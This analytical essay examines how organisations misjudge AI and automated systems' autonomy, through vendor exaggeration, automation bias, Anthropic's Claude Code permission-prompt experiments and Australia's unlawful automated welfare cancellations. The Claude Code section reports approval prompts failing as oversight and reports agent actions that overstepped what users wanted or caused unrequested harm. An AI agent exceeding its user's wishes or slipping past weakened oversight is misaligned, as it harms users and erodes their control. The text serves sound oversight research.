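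Presto's executives knew about the problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to quote an automation rate to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another objected that the company was advertising high accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". According to the SEC, Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the investigation. The D&O Diary reports that the SEC imposed no civil penalty. Presto had raised about $59 million from the two share offerings the SEC examined, so its financial incentive to exaggerate was much larger than the penalty.

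Vendors can exaggerate a product's autonomy without secretly having people do the work. In 2025, the research firm Gartner popularised the term "agent washing" for relabelling chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as AI agents. A company that buys one of these may believe the product chooses its own steps when it follows the same script every time.

These cases show that some companies exaggerate, but not how many. Prosecutors choose cases with documents that show what executives knew, and they have little reason to pursue a vendor that believed its own marketing. Public cases therefore overrepresent deliberate deception relative to honest error.

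### The supervisor who takes the blame

An organisation may also want a human supervisor on paper because that person can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure even though they had little control over the system.

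One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in control, made mistakes they did not recover from. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped the situation, partly by leaving crews with little practice at flying by hand.

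The claims handler who approves 200 rejections with one button is in a similar position. The record shows the handler's name and the time of the approval. If a newspaper reports that the insurer wrongly refused to pay for a child's operation, the managers who set up the batches can say an employee made an error, and the vendor can say its software only made a recommendation. Both have reason to keep describing the handler as the person who decides.

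The protection has limits because an employer is often legally responsible for what its staff do at work. The handler's name may spare the managers some embarrassment, but the insurer may still have to pay compensation. Regulators who look for meaningful involvement may also disregard the click. Elish's account doesn't require anyone to have planned the arrangement. The insurer may have added the button to satisfy an auditor and kept it because it didn't harm anyone with the power to remove it.

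The handler knows best what happens each evening but has little reason to describe it. Complaining that nobody could check 200 files in the time available would mean admitting to signing thousands of decisions without reading them.

### From false reports to false beliefs

The main objection to this argument is that incentives explain why people say false things, while misjudgement is about what they believe. Someone who profits from a false description is usually better off knowing the truth, if only to hide it. Saniger allegedly knew Nate's automation rate, and Presto's executives knew who was entering the orders. If every case were like these, incentives would explain misreporting but not misjudgement.

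But a false report from one organisation can mislead another. A restaurant chain that believed Presto's claim would have misjudged how much autonomy its own drive-through system had, even though it had no incentive to. The same can happen inside a company. Prosecutors say Saniger hid the automation rate from most of Nate's employees as well as from investors, so a salesperson there could have repeated the company's claim in good faith.

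Presto may also have been misled itself. Before it had its own technology, it used a supplier's and made the same claim that the product eliminated human order taking. Its executives understood that the supplier used human agents "to some extent". The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help the supplier's system needed, and that it published the supplier's performance figures without verifying them. In this case, Presto had a reason to repeat flattering figures and no comparable reason to check where they came from, but it was not hiding a figure that it knew.

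People in a company can also come to believe its own paperwork. Suppose a New York employer's lawyer writes a memo in 2023 stating that recruiters treat the software's score as one factor among several, so Local Law 144 does not apply. Recruiters have been instructed to use the score this way. Over the next three years applications triple, and recruiters begin to read only the highest-scoring ones. A new head of recruitment asks whether the company uses automated decision tools, and a colleague sends her the memo. She now wrongly believes that the score is still only one factor among several, though nobody has lied to her. The lawyer emphasised human judgement because it made the company exempt.

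This explanation seems plausible, and the British recruiters who cited their instructions to managers as evidence of human involvement fit it fairly well. But the link between the incentive and the belief is still an inference, because the regulator didn't trace where the recruiters' beliefs came from, and none of the New York studies followed a compliance document from the person who drafted it to a manager who relied on it.

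There is somewhat more evidence that organisations avoid finding out. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have a strong incentive towards "deliberate ignorance", because an audit creates a record that others can use against them. As an invented example of how strong this incentive could be, suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that its managers rely on a score enough for the law to apply. Investigating would cost $20,000. If they do rely on it that much, the employer would then have to spend $50,000 a year on an audit and notices. The expected cost of investigating in the first year is $20,000 plus half of $50,000, or $45,000.

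An employer that doesn't investigate pays a fine only if the law applies and the city notices. With a 50% chance that the law applies, a 2% chance of detection and the maximum annual fine of $547,500, the expected cost is about $5,500. The city would have to catch about 16% of violators before investigating became cheaper, and more if the employer also feared a lawsuit over the published results. The fine could be larger, because the law doesn't specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation.

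People who avoid a question often seem to settle on the convenient answer instead of admitting that they don't know, so ignorance can become a false belief. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients who collected no data on applicants' ethnicity or gender and concluded from this that their tools couldn't be biased. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with a denial that they had supplied the right data. These accounts concern bias rather than autonomy and come from people who sell audits, but they are the closest the New York research comes to describing how incentives affect what managers believe.

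We should expect such beliefs to last longest where the mistake harms somebody else. If a warehouse wrongly thinks that software has replaced its night staff, it will find out when the lorries don't leave. An employer that wrongly thinks its managers read every application may never notice, because the people harmed are applicants who don't know why they were rejected.

Comparing what companies tell investors and regulators about the same system could test the argument more directly. If incentives drive the descriptions, companies should consistently claim more autonomy to investors than to regulators. The surveys are roughly consistent with this, since executives surveyed by a professional-services firm reported far more AI decision-making than British financial firms reported to their regulators. But the surveys covered different organisations and asked different questions.

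Incentives don't explain some of the clearest errors well. Anthropic gained nothing from believing that its test machines were offline. Competition and cost may have made the company slower to monitor tests run with outside firms, but the false belief came from a misunderstanding with a contractor. The hiring managers only glanced at low-scoring candidates because they had a long list to get through and the software had already put the promising names at the top, not because they were trying to keep their employers exempt from anything.

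## The explanation from human attention and judgement

The hiring managers' long lists point to another explanation for autonomy gaps, which starts from what people do when they review a machine's work:

1. People who approve a machine's output feel that they have made the decision.
2. Their approval seldom changes the result.
3. They rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong.
4. Managers see that an approval step exists and infer that someone is really overseeing the machine.

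If all four premises are true, an organisation can sincerely believe that its staff are making decisions that software is actually making, even if nobody gains from the mistake. The argument can't explain the opposite mistake, where a company thinks that software is doing work that people are quietly doing.

According to this argument, the reviewer wrongly believes that they made the decision, and the manager wrongly believes that somebody did. Most of the research measures how often reviewers let a machine's errors through, rather than either of these beliefs.

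### Watching a machine that usually works

Psychologists were studying this problem long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch for faults and take over if one occurred. It cites studies of vigilance, the ability to stay attentive while waiting for rare events. These found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

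Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An "approve" button has the same weakness, since a record of 200 clicks shows that someone was present but is little evidence that they considered what they approved.

Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". A person can't follow a computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the process because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

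People who only supervise also lose *situational awareness*, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who steps in when an alarm sounds has had no such preparation, and may also be out of practice. A programmer is probably in a similar position when an agent that has worked alone for forty minutes asks for permission to run a command. Whether the command is safe may depend on a dozen earlier steps that the programmer didn't see.

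The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to most people who review AI output. Bainbridge's operators were waiting for something to happen, while a claims handler with 200 files has something to do every few seconds. Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is closer to the handler's situation. It covers failing to notice a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission) and following the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission).

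Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and found that people monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention. Experts and novices were both susceptible, simple practice did not fix the problem, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This last finding matters for the British employers who cited their instructions to hiring managers as evidence of human involvement. An instruction to consider every candidate may do very little if the screen puts the promising ones at the top.

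*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that researchers have also found the bias in people with only one task, perhaps because checking the output was itself complicated. Findings on time pressure conflict, so giving reviewers more time may help in some jobs and not in others.

### Recent experiments

To measure automation bias, an experimenter has to separate the machine's influence from the person's own mistakes. If a doctor would have missed a tumour anyway, we can't blame the error on software that also missed it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common solution, which is to record the person's judgement before showing them the machine's output, then count the cases in which they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

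*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar sequence to compare people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases (143 cases), and the other in 3.9% (20 cases).

These rates are low enough to cast some doubt on the argument. But the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which most reviewers at work never do. A claims handler who hasn't opened the file doesn't yet have an opinion that the software's advice could change. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't show how often people overlook a problem that the AI fails to mention.

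The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that is more like ordinary review work. In it, 2,784 participants did an annotation task in which an AI system suggested the labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens require this kind of extra effort. If the insurer's handler can accept a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the screen's design will cause some of the handler's agreement.

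The best evidence against the idea that people are generally unable to review machines comes from a comparison of earlier experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing tasks quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did the same, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

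This comparison is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey, who said that experts were susceptible but not that they were equally susceptible. But it means we shouldn't apply results from crowdworkers to a radiologist reading a scan. Those results may apply quite well to the claims handler, who is an expert but has a quota to meet and gets no credit for finding errors.

### What Claude Code users approve

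The largest recent study of approvals concerns Claude Code, an agent that has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

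Anthropic concluded that many users were probably clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands were probably safe. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But programmers may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, while a request to run a routine test gives them little to disagree with. We would therefore expect users to reject plans much more often than commands even if they read every prompt.

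Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

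The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall may be because testers who rushed reached the fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless people may be overrepresented among the later results.

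Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers were with a stranger's, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, its automated check on the agent's actions, and the company benefits commercially if its agents can work longer without interruption. Still, the result reflects badly on a safeguard that Anthropic had designed and made the default.

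In the same test, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Combining both sets of decisions raises the share blocked to 89.6%. A company that required both checks could truthfully say that a person approved every command, but that person would have caught almost nothing that auto mode missed.

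Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The classifier at that time missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. People had stopped at least some of these actions, because Anthropic assembled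 the set partly from actions that its employees had denied.

The experiment strongly supports the premise that approval seldom changes the result, and it shows that approval often fails to change the result when it should. Its findings apply most clearly to a long series of similar prompts about somebody else's project.

### Mistakes that nobody hears about

A tester who approved the dangerous command saw nothing bad happen, and real users will often have the same experience. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer approves 200 a day without reading them. On about 82% of days, none of the commands will be dangerous, and some of the dangerous ones on other days will cause no visible damage. Most of the programmer's experience will therefore suggest that reading the prompts is a waste of time.

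Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by controlling it and seeing what their actions do. She also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that operators see no trend until the problem is out of control. An agent that works around an error without reporting it may similarly keep its user from noticing a problem until it is serious.

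How much reviewers learn depends heavily on the kind of mistake. A programmer who lets an agent delete the wrong folder will probably find out the same day, but may never find out about a leaked password. A lender learns which of its approved borrowers default, but if it wrongly rejects someone who would have repaid, its records won't show the error. Recruiters see how the people they hire perform, but hear almost nothing about the people they turn down. In such jobs, reviewers could work for years without discovering that they approve bad rejections.

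The third premise therefore seems right for rejections and silent failures, but often wrong for failures that everyone can see. This is mostly an inference from how the work is organised, because none of the experiments above compared reviewers who learned about their mistakes with reviewers who did not. It is also unclear how an employer should supply the missing feedback. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failures were artificially increased to keep them alert, and seeded-error tests carry the same risk.

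### When agreeing with the machine is the right decision

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with an AI may do so because the AI is nearly always right. *Human oversight of AI*, by Langer, Baum and Laux in In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital tool, DocBot, that gives the right answer for 90% of patients, while doctors do so for 80%. It considers how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

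We can work this out if we assume that there are only two possible diagnoses and that DocBot's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Among 100 patients, we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DocBot right | 72 | 18 |
| DocBot wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and DocBot disagree about 26 patients, and DocBot is right about 18 of them. The doctor would get 80 patients right by always keeping their own diagnosis and 90 by always deferring to DocBot. To do better than DocBot alone, the doctor has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or over 69%. A doctor with no particular ability to tell when DocBot is wrong should therefore defer every time.

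Real doctors often do have such insight, because they can examine the patient and DocBot can't. But In-Mind reports that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged output from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and reports that it was difficult to give them help that made a meaningful difference.

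This objection shows that a 97% approval rate does not by itself prove negligence. But it doesn't explain why the testers approved clearly dangerous commands, and it doesn't remove the autonomy gap. If the doctor defers every time without examining the case, DocBot is choosing the diagnoses, and a hospital that believes its doctors choose them is mistaken, even if its patients are better off. There is no gap if the doctor examines each case before agreeing.

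### Intervening instead of approving

Skilled users may also have good reason to stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding. He usually has three or four sessions open and says he will "just check in when I need to". When the work affects other teams, such as when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each step. Anthropic's usage data suggest he is fairly typical, since experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

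If Kai stops an agent whenever it heads in the wrong direction, he influences the result more than someone who clicks through 200 prompts, but an approval rate wouldn't measure that influence. He also understands how he is supervising the agent, and presumably many others do too. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. People who switch off the prompts are unlikely to believe that they are approving every command.

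But Kai has to know when he is needed. With four agents running at once, he faces the same problem as Bainbridge's operators, who had to intervene in a process they had not been following. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether users know when to intervene, because they might interrupt often and still miss the occasions that matter. Kai is also a customer Anthropic chose for an article promoting the feature.

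Some users may have given their agent more autonomy than they realise. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% had rules such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere just as a shell command can. A developer who wrote such a rule to avoid approving routine tests might well think it covered only those tests.

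This objection therefore holds for users who know what they have delegated and can tell when to step in. It applies less well to the claims handler, who sees each batch once and cannot intervene later.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws assume that a person in the process will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people can't do the checking that the policies require. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, so governments go on using faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame instead of the vendor and the agency.

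In *State v. Loomis*, one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. This safeguard works only if judges can give the score limited weight and notice when they are giving it more. Green doubts they can, because people often don't notice how an algorithm has changed their decisions.

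He proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then approve or reject the plan through a democratic process.

Some of Green's critics, and some who largely agree with him, think that catching errors is too narrow a test. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for many reasons, each calling for different rules. A benefits officer who can't spot the algorithm's errors might still explain a refusal to the applicant or listen to an appeal. Crootof and colleagues nevertheless agree that policymakers have been careless about adding people to automated processes, and they want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one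 system.

Green's claim about what people can do is also too strong if meant to cover everyone. The studies of experts on realistic tasks found little or no automation bias, and reviewers of loan pricing added information that the algorithm lacked. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as achievable under the right conditions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) attributes many failures to technical design decisions outside the reviewer's control and warns against scapegoating the reviewer.

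Green could accept most of this, because his proposal lets an agency use human reviewers if it has evidence that they catch errors. The main disagreement is over who has to produce that evidence, and when. Much of the difficulty may also come from workload rather than a fixed limit of human judgement. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An agency could fix that by hiring more staff, though it might then lose the savings it bought the algorithm for.

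There is good evidence that human oversight legitimises algorithms to the public, as he claims. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies show that people are more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved, and that a human's presence can increase trust even if the person improves nothing. Whether oversight rules also lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected is harder to establish, because we would need to know what the agencies would have done without the rules.

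Regulators have partly answered Green by refusing to count a token click as human involvement, but an organisation can still mistake such a click for real involvement, as most of the British recruiters apparently did.

### How good the evidence is for each mistake

There is strong evidence that reviewers miss errors, particularly when they have many similar cases and correcting one takes effort, but much weaker evidence that they believe they are deciding. No participants in the experiments above were asked who had made the decision. Green's observation that people don't notice an algorithm's influence supports the premise that reviewers believe they are deciding, but the Claude Code users who turned off their prompts had evidently noticed that they weren't reviewing commands. The artists and musicians Anthropic interviewed are an intermediate case, since many wanted control but acknowledged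 that they didn't always have it.

Researchers could easily test the premise by adding a question to an experiment like Anthropic's. After each session, they could ask the testers how many of the commands they had read closely enough to reject a dangerous one. If most of the 86% who approved the dangerous command said "nearly all", they would have misjudged their own part in the process, whereas if they said "hardly any", they would have been inattentive but aware of it.

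The best evidence for the manager's mistake is the British regulator's recruitment work. It covers real organisations, although some of those employers may have misunderstood the law rather than their own hiring process. The research on trust suggests that managers may make this mistake because they find a human presence as reassuring as the public does. But its participants were mostly members of the public and people affected by AI decisions. Managers have more reason to be sceptical, and many could check the records.

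Managers and staff can each misjudge the software's autonomy while the other group judges it correctly. A manager who has studied the file-access logs may know that the software effectively makes the decisions, while the staff who approve them believe they are making the decisions themselves. At the insurer, the claims handler knows that nobody reads the files, but the managers are unaware of this. Research on attention can explain why the handler stopped reading, but not why the managers never heard about it.

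## The explanation from how information moves inside and between organisations

The insurer's managers could remain unaware of the unread files for years without anyone lying to them. The handler may suppose that the managers know, since they designed the batches, and the managers may suppose that the handler would complain if the batches were too large. As an argument:

1. People with different jobs each know part of what a system does.
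2. Each person's beliefs are reasonable given what they know, but incomplete.
3. Nobody has the job of putting the parts together.
4. The organisation's official belief can therefore be false even though no individual was careless.

Unlike the argument from attention, this explanation can account for both why organisations overestimate their AI's autonomy and why they underestimate it. The property company believed in automation that didn't exist because the people who knew about the typists worked for another organisation.

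The best-documented example comes from Australia's unemployment payments. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so it should have been easier to understand than an AI agent.

### A law that changed while the software stayed the same

Australians who receive unemployment payments usually have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since July 2018 the government has used a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, while another agency, Services Australia, pays the money and imposes the most serious penalties. People who repeatedly miss their obligations enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure costs them four weeks of income, after which they have to apply for the payment again.

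The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how these cancellations worked. An official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, he or she recorded the failure on the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022 the computer was only carrying out the law, under which the penalty "must" follow if there was no excuse.

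On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Even if someone had no excuse, an official now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be, for example, if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. Neither agency changed its instructions to staff or the computer system, so the software kept performing the same step. From 8 April, however, that step decided a question that the law required an official to consider.

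A person still made a real decision about the excuse in every case, so anyone who asked only whether the process involved a human would have correctly heard that it did.

*Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) reports that the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR stopped them in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service.

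### Two teams that were each half right

DEWR's policy team knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically, but didn't realise that the new wording made this unlawful. Its legal team knew that the wording didn't allow for automated decisions, but apparently didn't know how cancellations worked in practice. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the policy team had thought the legal team understood the process, including the automation. The legal team had thought the policy team understood the implications of the wording. Either team could have discovered the mistake by checking its assumption with the other.

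In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the Bill and said that it did not want to change how processes operated at that stage. Services Australia replied that it needed more detail about the removal of "must", and that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the Bill was intended to support existing processes and that it understood there were no impacts on Services Australia. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again. DEWR had explained what it intended the change to do, but Services Australia needed to know what the new wording would require.

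The Ombudsman acknowledges that the Bill was large and the agencies had little time, but he thinks the policy team should have briefed the lawyers on the automation, the lawyers should have asked about it, and Services Australia should have examined DEWR's answer more closely. The argument's conclusion that nobody was careless is therefore too strong for this case. The evidence fits a weaker version, in which several ordinary lapses, each usually harmless, together produced a false belief because nobody later compared the finished law with the running system.

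Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review that DEWR commissioned, suggests that such misunderstandings were common. Deloitte repeatedly found staff confusing what the law intended, what the policy was and what the system did. DEWR's documents listed more than 370 rules built into the software but did not consistently connect them to the law. Staff had to reconstruct how the system had handled a particular person's case from technical records.

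DEWR later released internal papers on the affair, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025). According to the summary of Deloitte's review in these papers, only 23% of the rules were fully mapped to legislation.

Deloitte's review calls for some caution because the firm reissued it in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and errors in its summary of a court case. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the use of AI in the report among the topics senators discussed. Deloitte says the corrections don't affect its findings. The findings about confused staff and unmapped rules are probably sound, because they draw on DEWR's own documents and interviews and because DEWR has described its governance as "fragmented across legal, policy and operations".

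### Why the quality checks missed it

Both agencies checked their work. DEWR reviewed penalties, trained decision-makers and tested the software before each release. The software tests compared the code with business rules that still reflected the old law, so the code could pass every test while every cancellation it made was unlawful.

Services Australia's quality checkers did assess whether legislation supported decisions. But the agency believed automatic cancellation was lawful, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks the checkers would have been unlikely to object to it. Another team investigated cases where a customer had suffered a serious adverse outcome. It looked for signs such as poor administration, and an automatic cancellation would have looked like the system working properly. DEWR's agreement with Services Australia required the agency only to supply case studies when DEWR asked.

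More checks of this kind wouldn't have helped, because they would all have relied on the same outdated information.

An error rate can have the same weakness. Deloitte calculated a detected error rate of less than 0.01% by comparing the 1,326 people affected by known IT defects over five years with the more than 640,000 cases the system handles in an average month. The 1,326 don't include the 964 people whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, because the software had done what its rules specified. The rate also looks low because most of the monthly cases presumably involved no penalty.

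The people who lost their payments could not easily have pointed out the mistake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not sufficiently explain its penalty decisions. Recipients would have struggled to work out from these letters that an official was supposed to consider more than their excuse.

Outside lawyers from the Australian Government Solicitor, which provides legal services to government, found the problem while meeting DEWR about a related matter on 11 September 2023. They noted that the computer system might be imposing penalties inconsistently with the law. The problem had gone undetected for 17 months, about twice the longest detection lag at the AI laboratories.

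### Ten months between the warning and the pause

DEWR stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers raised the problem. The delay suggests that ignorance was not the whole explanation, and that DEWR was willing to let a doubtful practice continue.

Natalie James, then Secretary of DEWR, defended the delay in a letter to the Ombudsman. She wrote that the "convoluted design" of the decision-making had complicated the legal advice, and that she did not consider that she had advice based on all the relevant facts until July 2024.

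The chronology that DEWR attached to her letter gives this some support. DEWR took nearly six weeks to send a formal request for advice, partly because it was consulting Services Australia. The lawyers then needed to know how the computer system worked, which DEWR also had to ask Services Australia. The lawyers provided draft advice on 25 March, but in May their chief counsel said they had to reconsider it because of new information. DEWR was still answering their questions in May and June. On 3 July the lawyers withdrew the draft and gave their likely conclusions in a memorandum, and DEWR paused the cancellations the next day.

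The government's own lawyers needed months to establish how the system made decisions, which is good evidence that knowledge of it was badly scattered. But scattered knowledge explains why the legal answer took so long better than it explains why DEWR kept cancelling payments in the meantime.

A pause would have cost very little. The agencies averaged about 37 unlawful cancellations a month, and people compensated by December 2025 had received about A$1,450 each. If DEWR had paused at once and the lawyers had then found the process lawful, it would have paid roughly A$50,000 a month that it didn't owe. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers' first warning and about 120 after the March draft. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR knew enough to act once it had that draft, and that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

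James also felt bound by the law. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her as telling a Senate hearing, "I can't not administer the [Social Security] Act." This is a better reason for keeping the wider scheme running than for continuing these cancellations, which the amended law permitted but no longer required.

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, has opposed the scheme since 2018 and warned successive ministers about the harm it causes, as it recalled when welcoming the investigation (ACOSS, 2025). Others warned a parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 law about the risks of automation. These warnings gave the agencies reason to be careful, but the Ombudsman doesn't report that any of them identified the missing discretion. Services Australia came much closer to identifying it when it asked about "must".

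Some of DEWR's other delays are harder to attribute to missing information. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty zone for too long, but DEWR did not release a fix until August and September 2023. The 2022 law also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who use digital employment services. DEWR clearly knew about this obligation, because it drafted a framework and then put it off to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. That policy was a response to the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme in which automation had done serious harm. In autumn 2026 DEWR was still considering feedback on a draft of the framework.

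DEWR was also slow to tell anyone else. It did not publicly announce the July pause, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until 27 November 2024.

Any motive is less clear. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that stigma against unemployed people may have contributed to weak oversight of the companies that help run the scheme. InnovationAus reports that the supply of job seekers to private employment providers may have influenced the government's response to earlier computer faults. DEWR may have wanted to avoid another scandal so soon after Robodebt. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations.

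Scattered information therefore explains the 17 months before September 2023 well. From then on, DEWR seriously doubted what it had wrongly been confident about, and for at least the last three months its problem was mainly a failure to act.

On 24 September 2024 the Secretary paused cancellations under a different provision, which covers people who don't re-engage with the employment service within four weeks. Between October and December the computer nevertheless cancelled 45 people's payments under it. The Secretary had withdrawn the autonomy granted to the system, but it could still cancel payments. Motive explains almost none of this, because nobody had an obvious reason to defy her and DEWR was already on the alert for errors of this kind. Deloitte's urgent recommendations included stopping DEWR's computers from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers.

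Many more people may have lost payments unlawfully under that other provision. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, another advocacy group, that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has noted concerns about the provision but did not investigate it in these two reports.

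### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined a similar question about ignorance and motive in the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that over several years they had come to regard damage to the seals as acceptable. She was disputing a common explanation, that the managers knowingly took the risk because they were under pressure to keep to the schedule.

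Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch Challenger partly by what she called *structural secrecy*, the way an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them. Specialists understand details that their colleagues can't judge. Reports get shorter and lose their qualifications as they move up the hierarchy. People with too much to read rely on signals, such as whether a trusted colleague has signed. Before the launch, the managers who heard the engineers' objections considered the matter settled at their level, so the officials who gave final approval never learned of the dispute.

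Much of this happened in Australia too. DEWR's summaries of a large Bill described the change from "must" to "may" as giving more flexibility, which was true but didn't reveal that the computer system would have to change. DEWR says it also consulted other government bodies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that these bodies would have had no meaningful view of the automation unless DEWR told them.

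Structural secrecy cannot by itself explain why a particular belief is false, because nearly every organisation has specialists and summaries, and presumably most organisations are right about most of their systems. In Australia, the belief that automatic cancellation was lawful had been true for nearly four years. It became false when the law changed, and nobody had the job of noticing that it had.

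### Work as imagined and work as done

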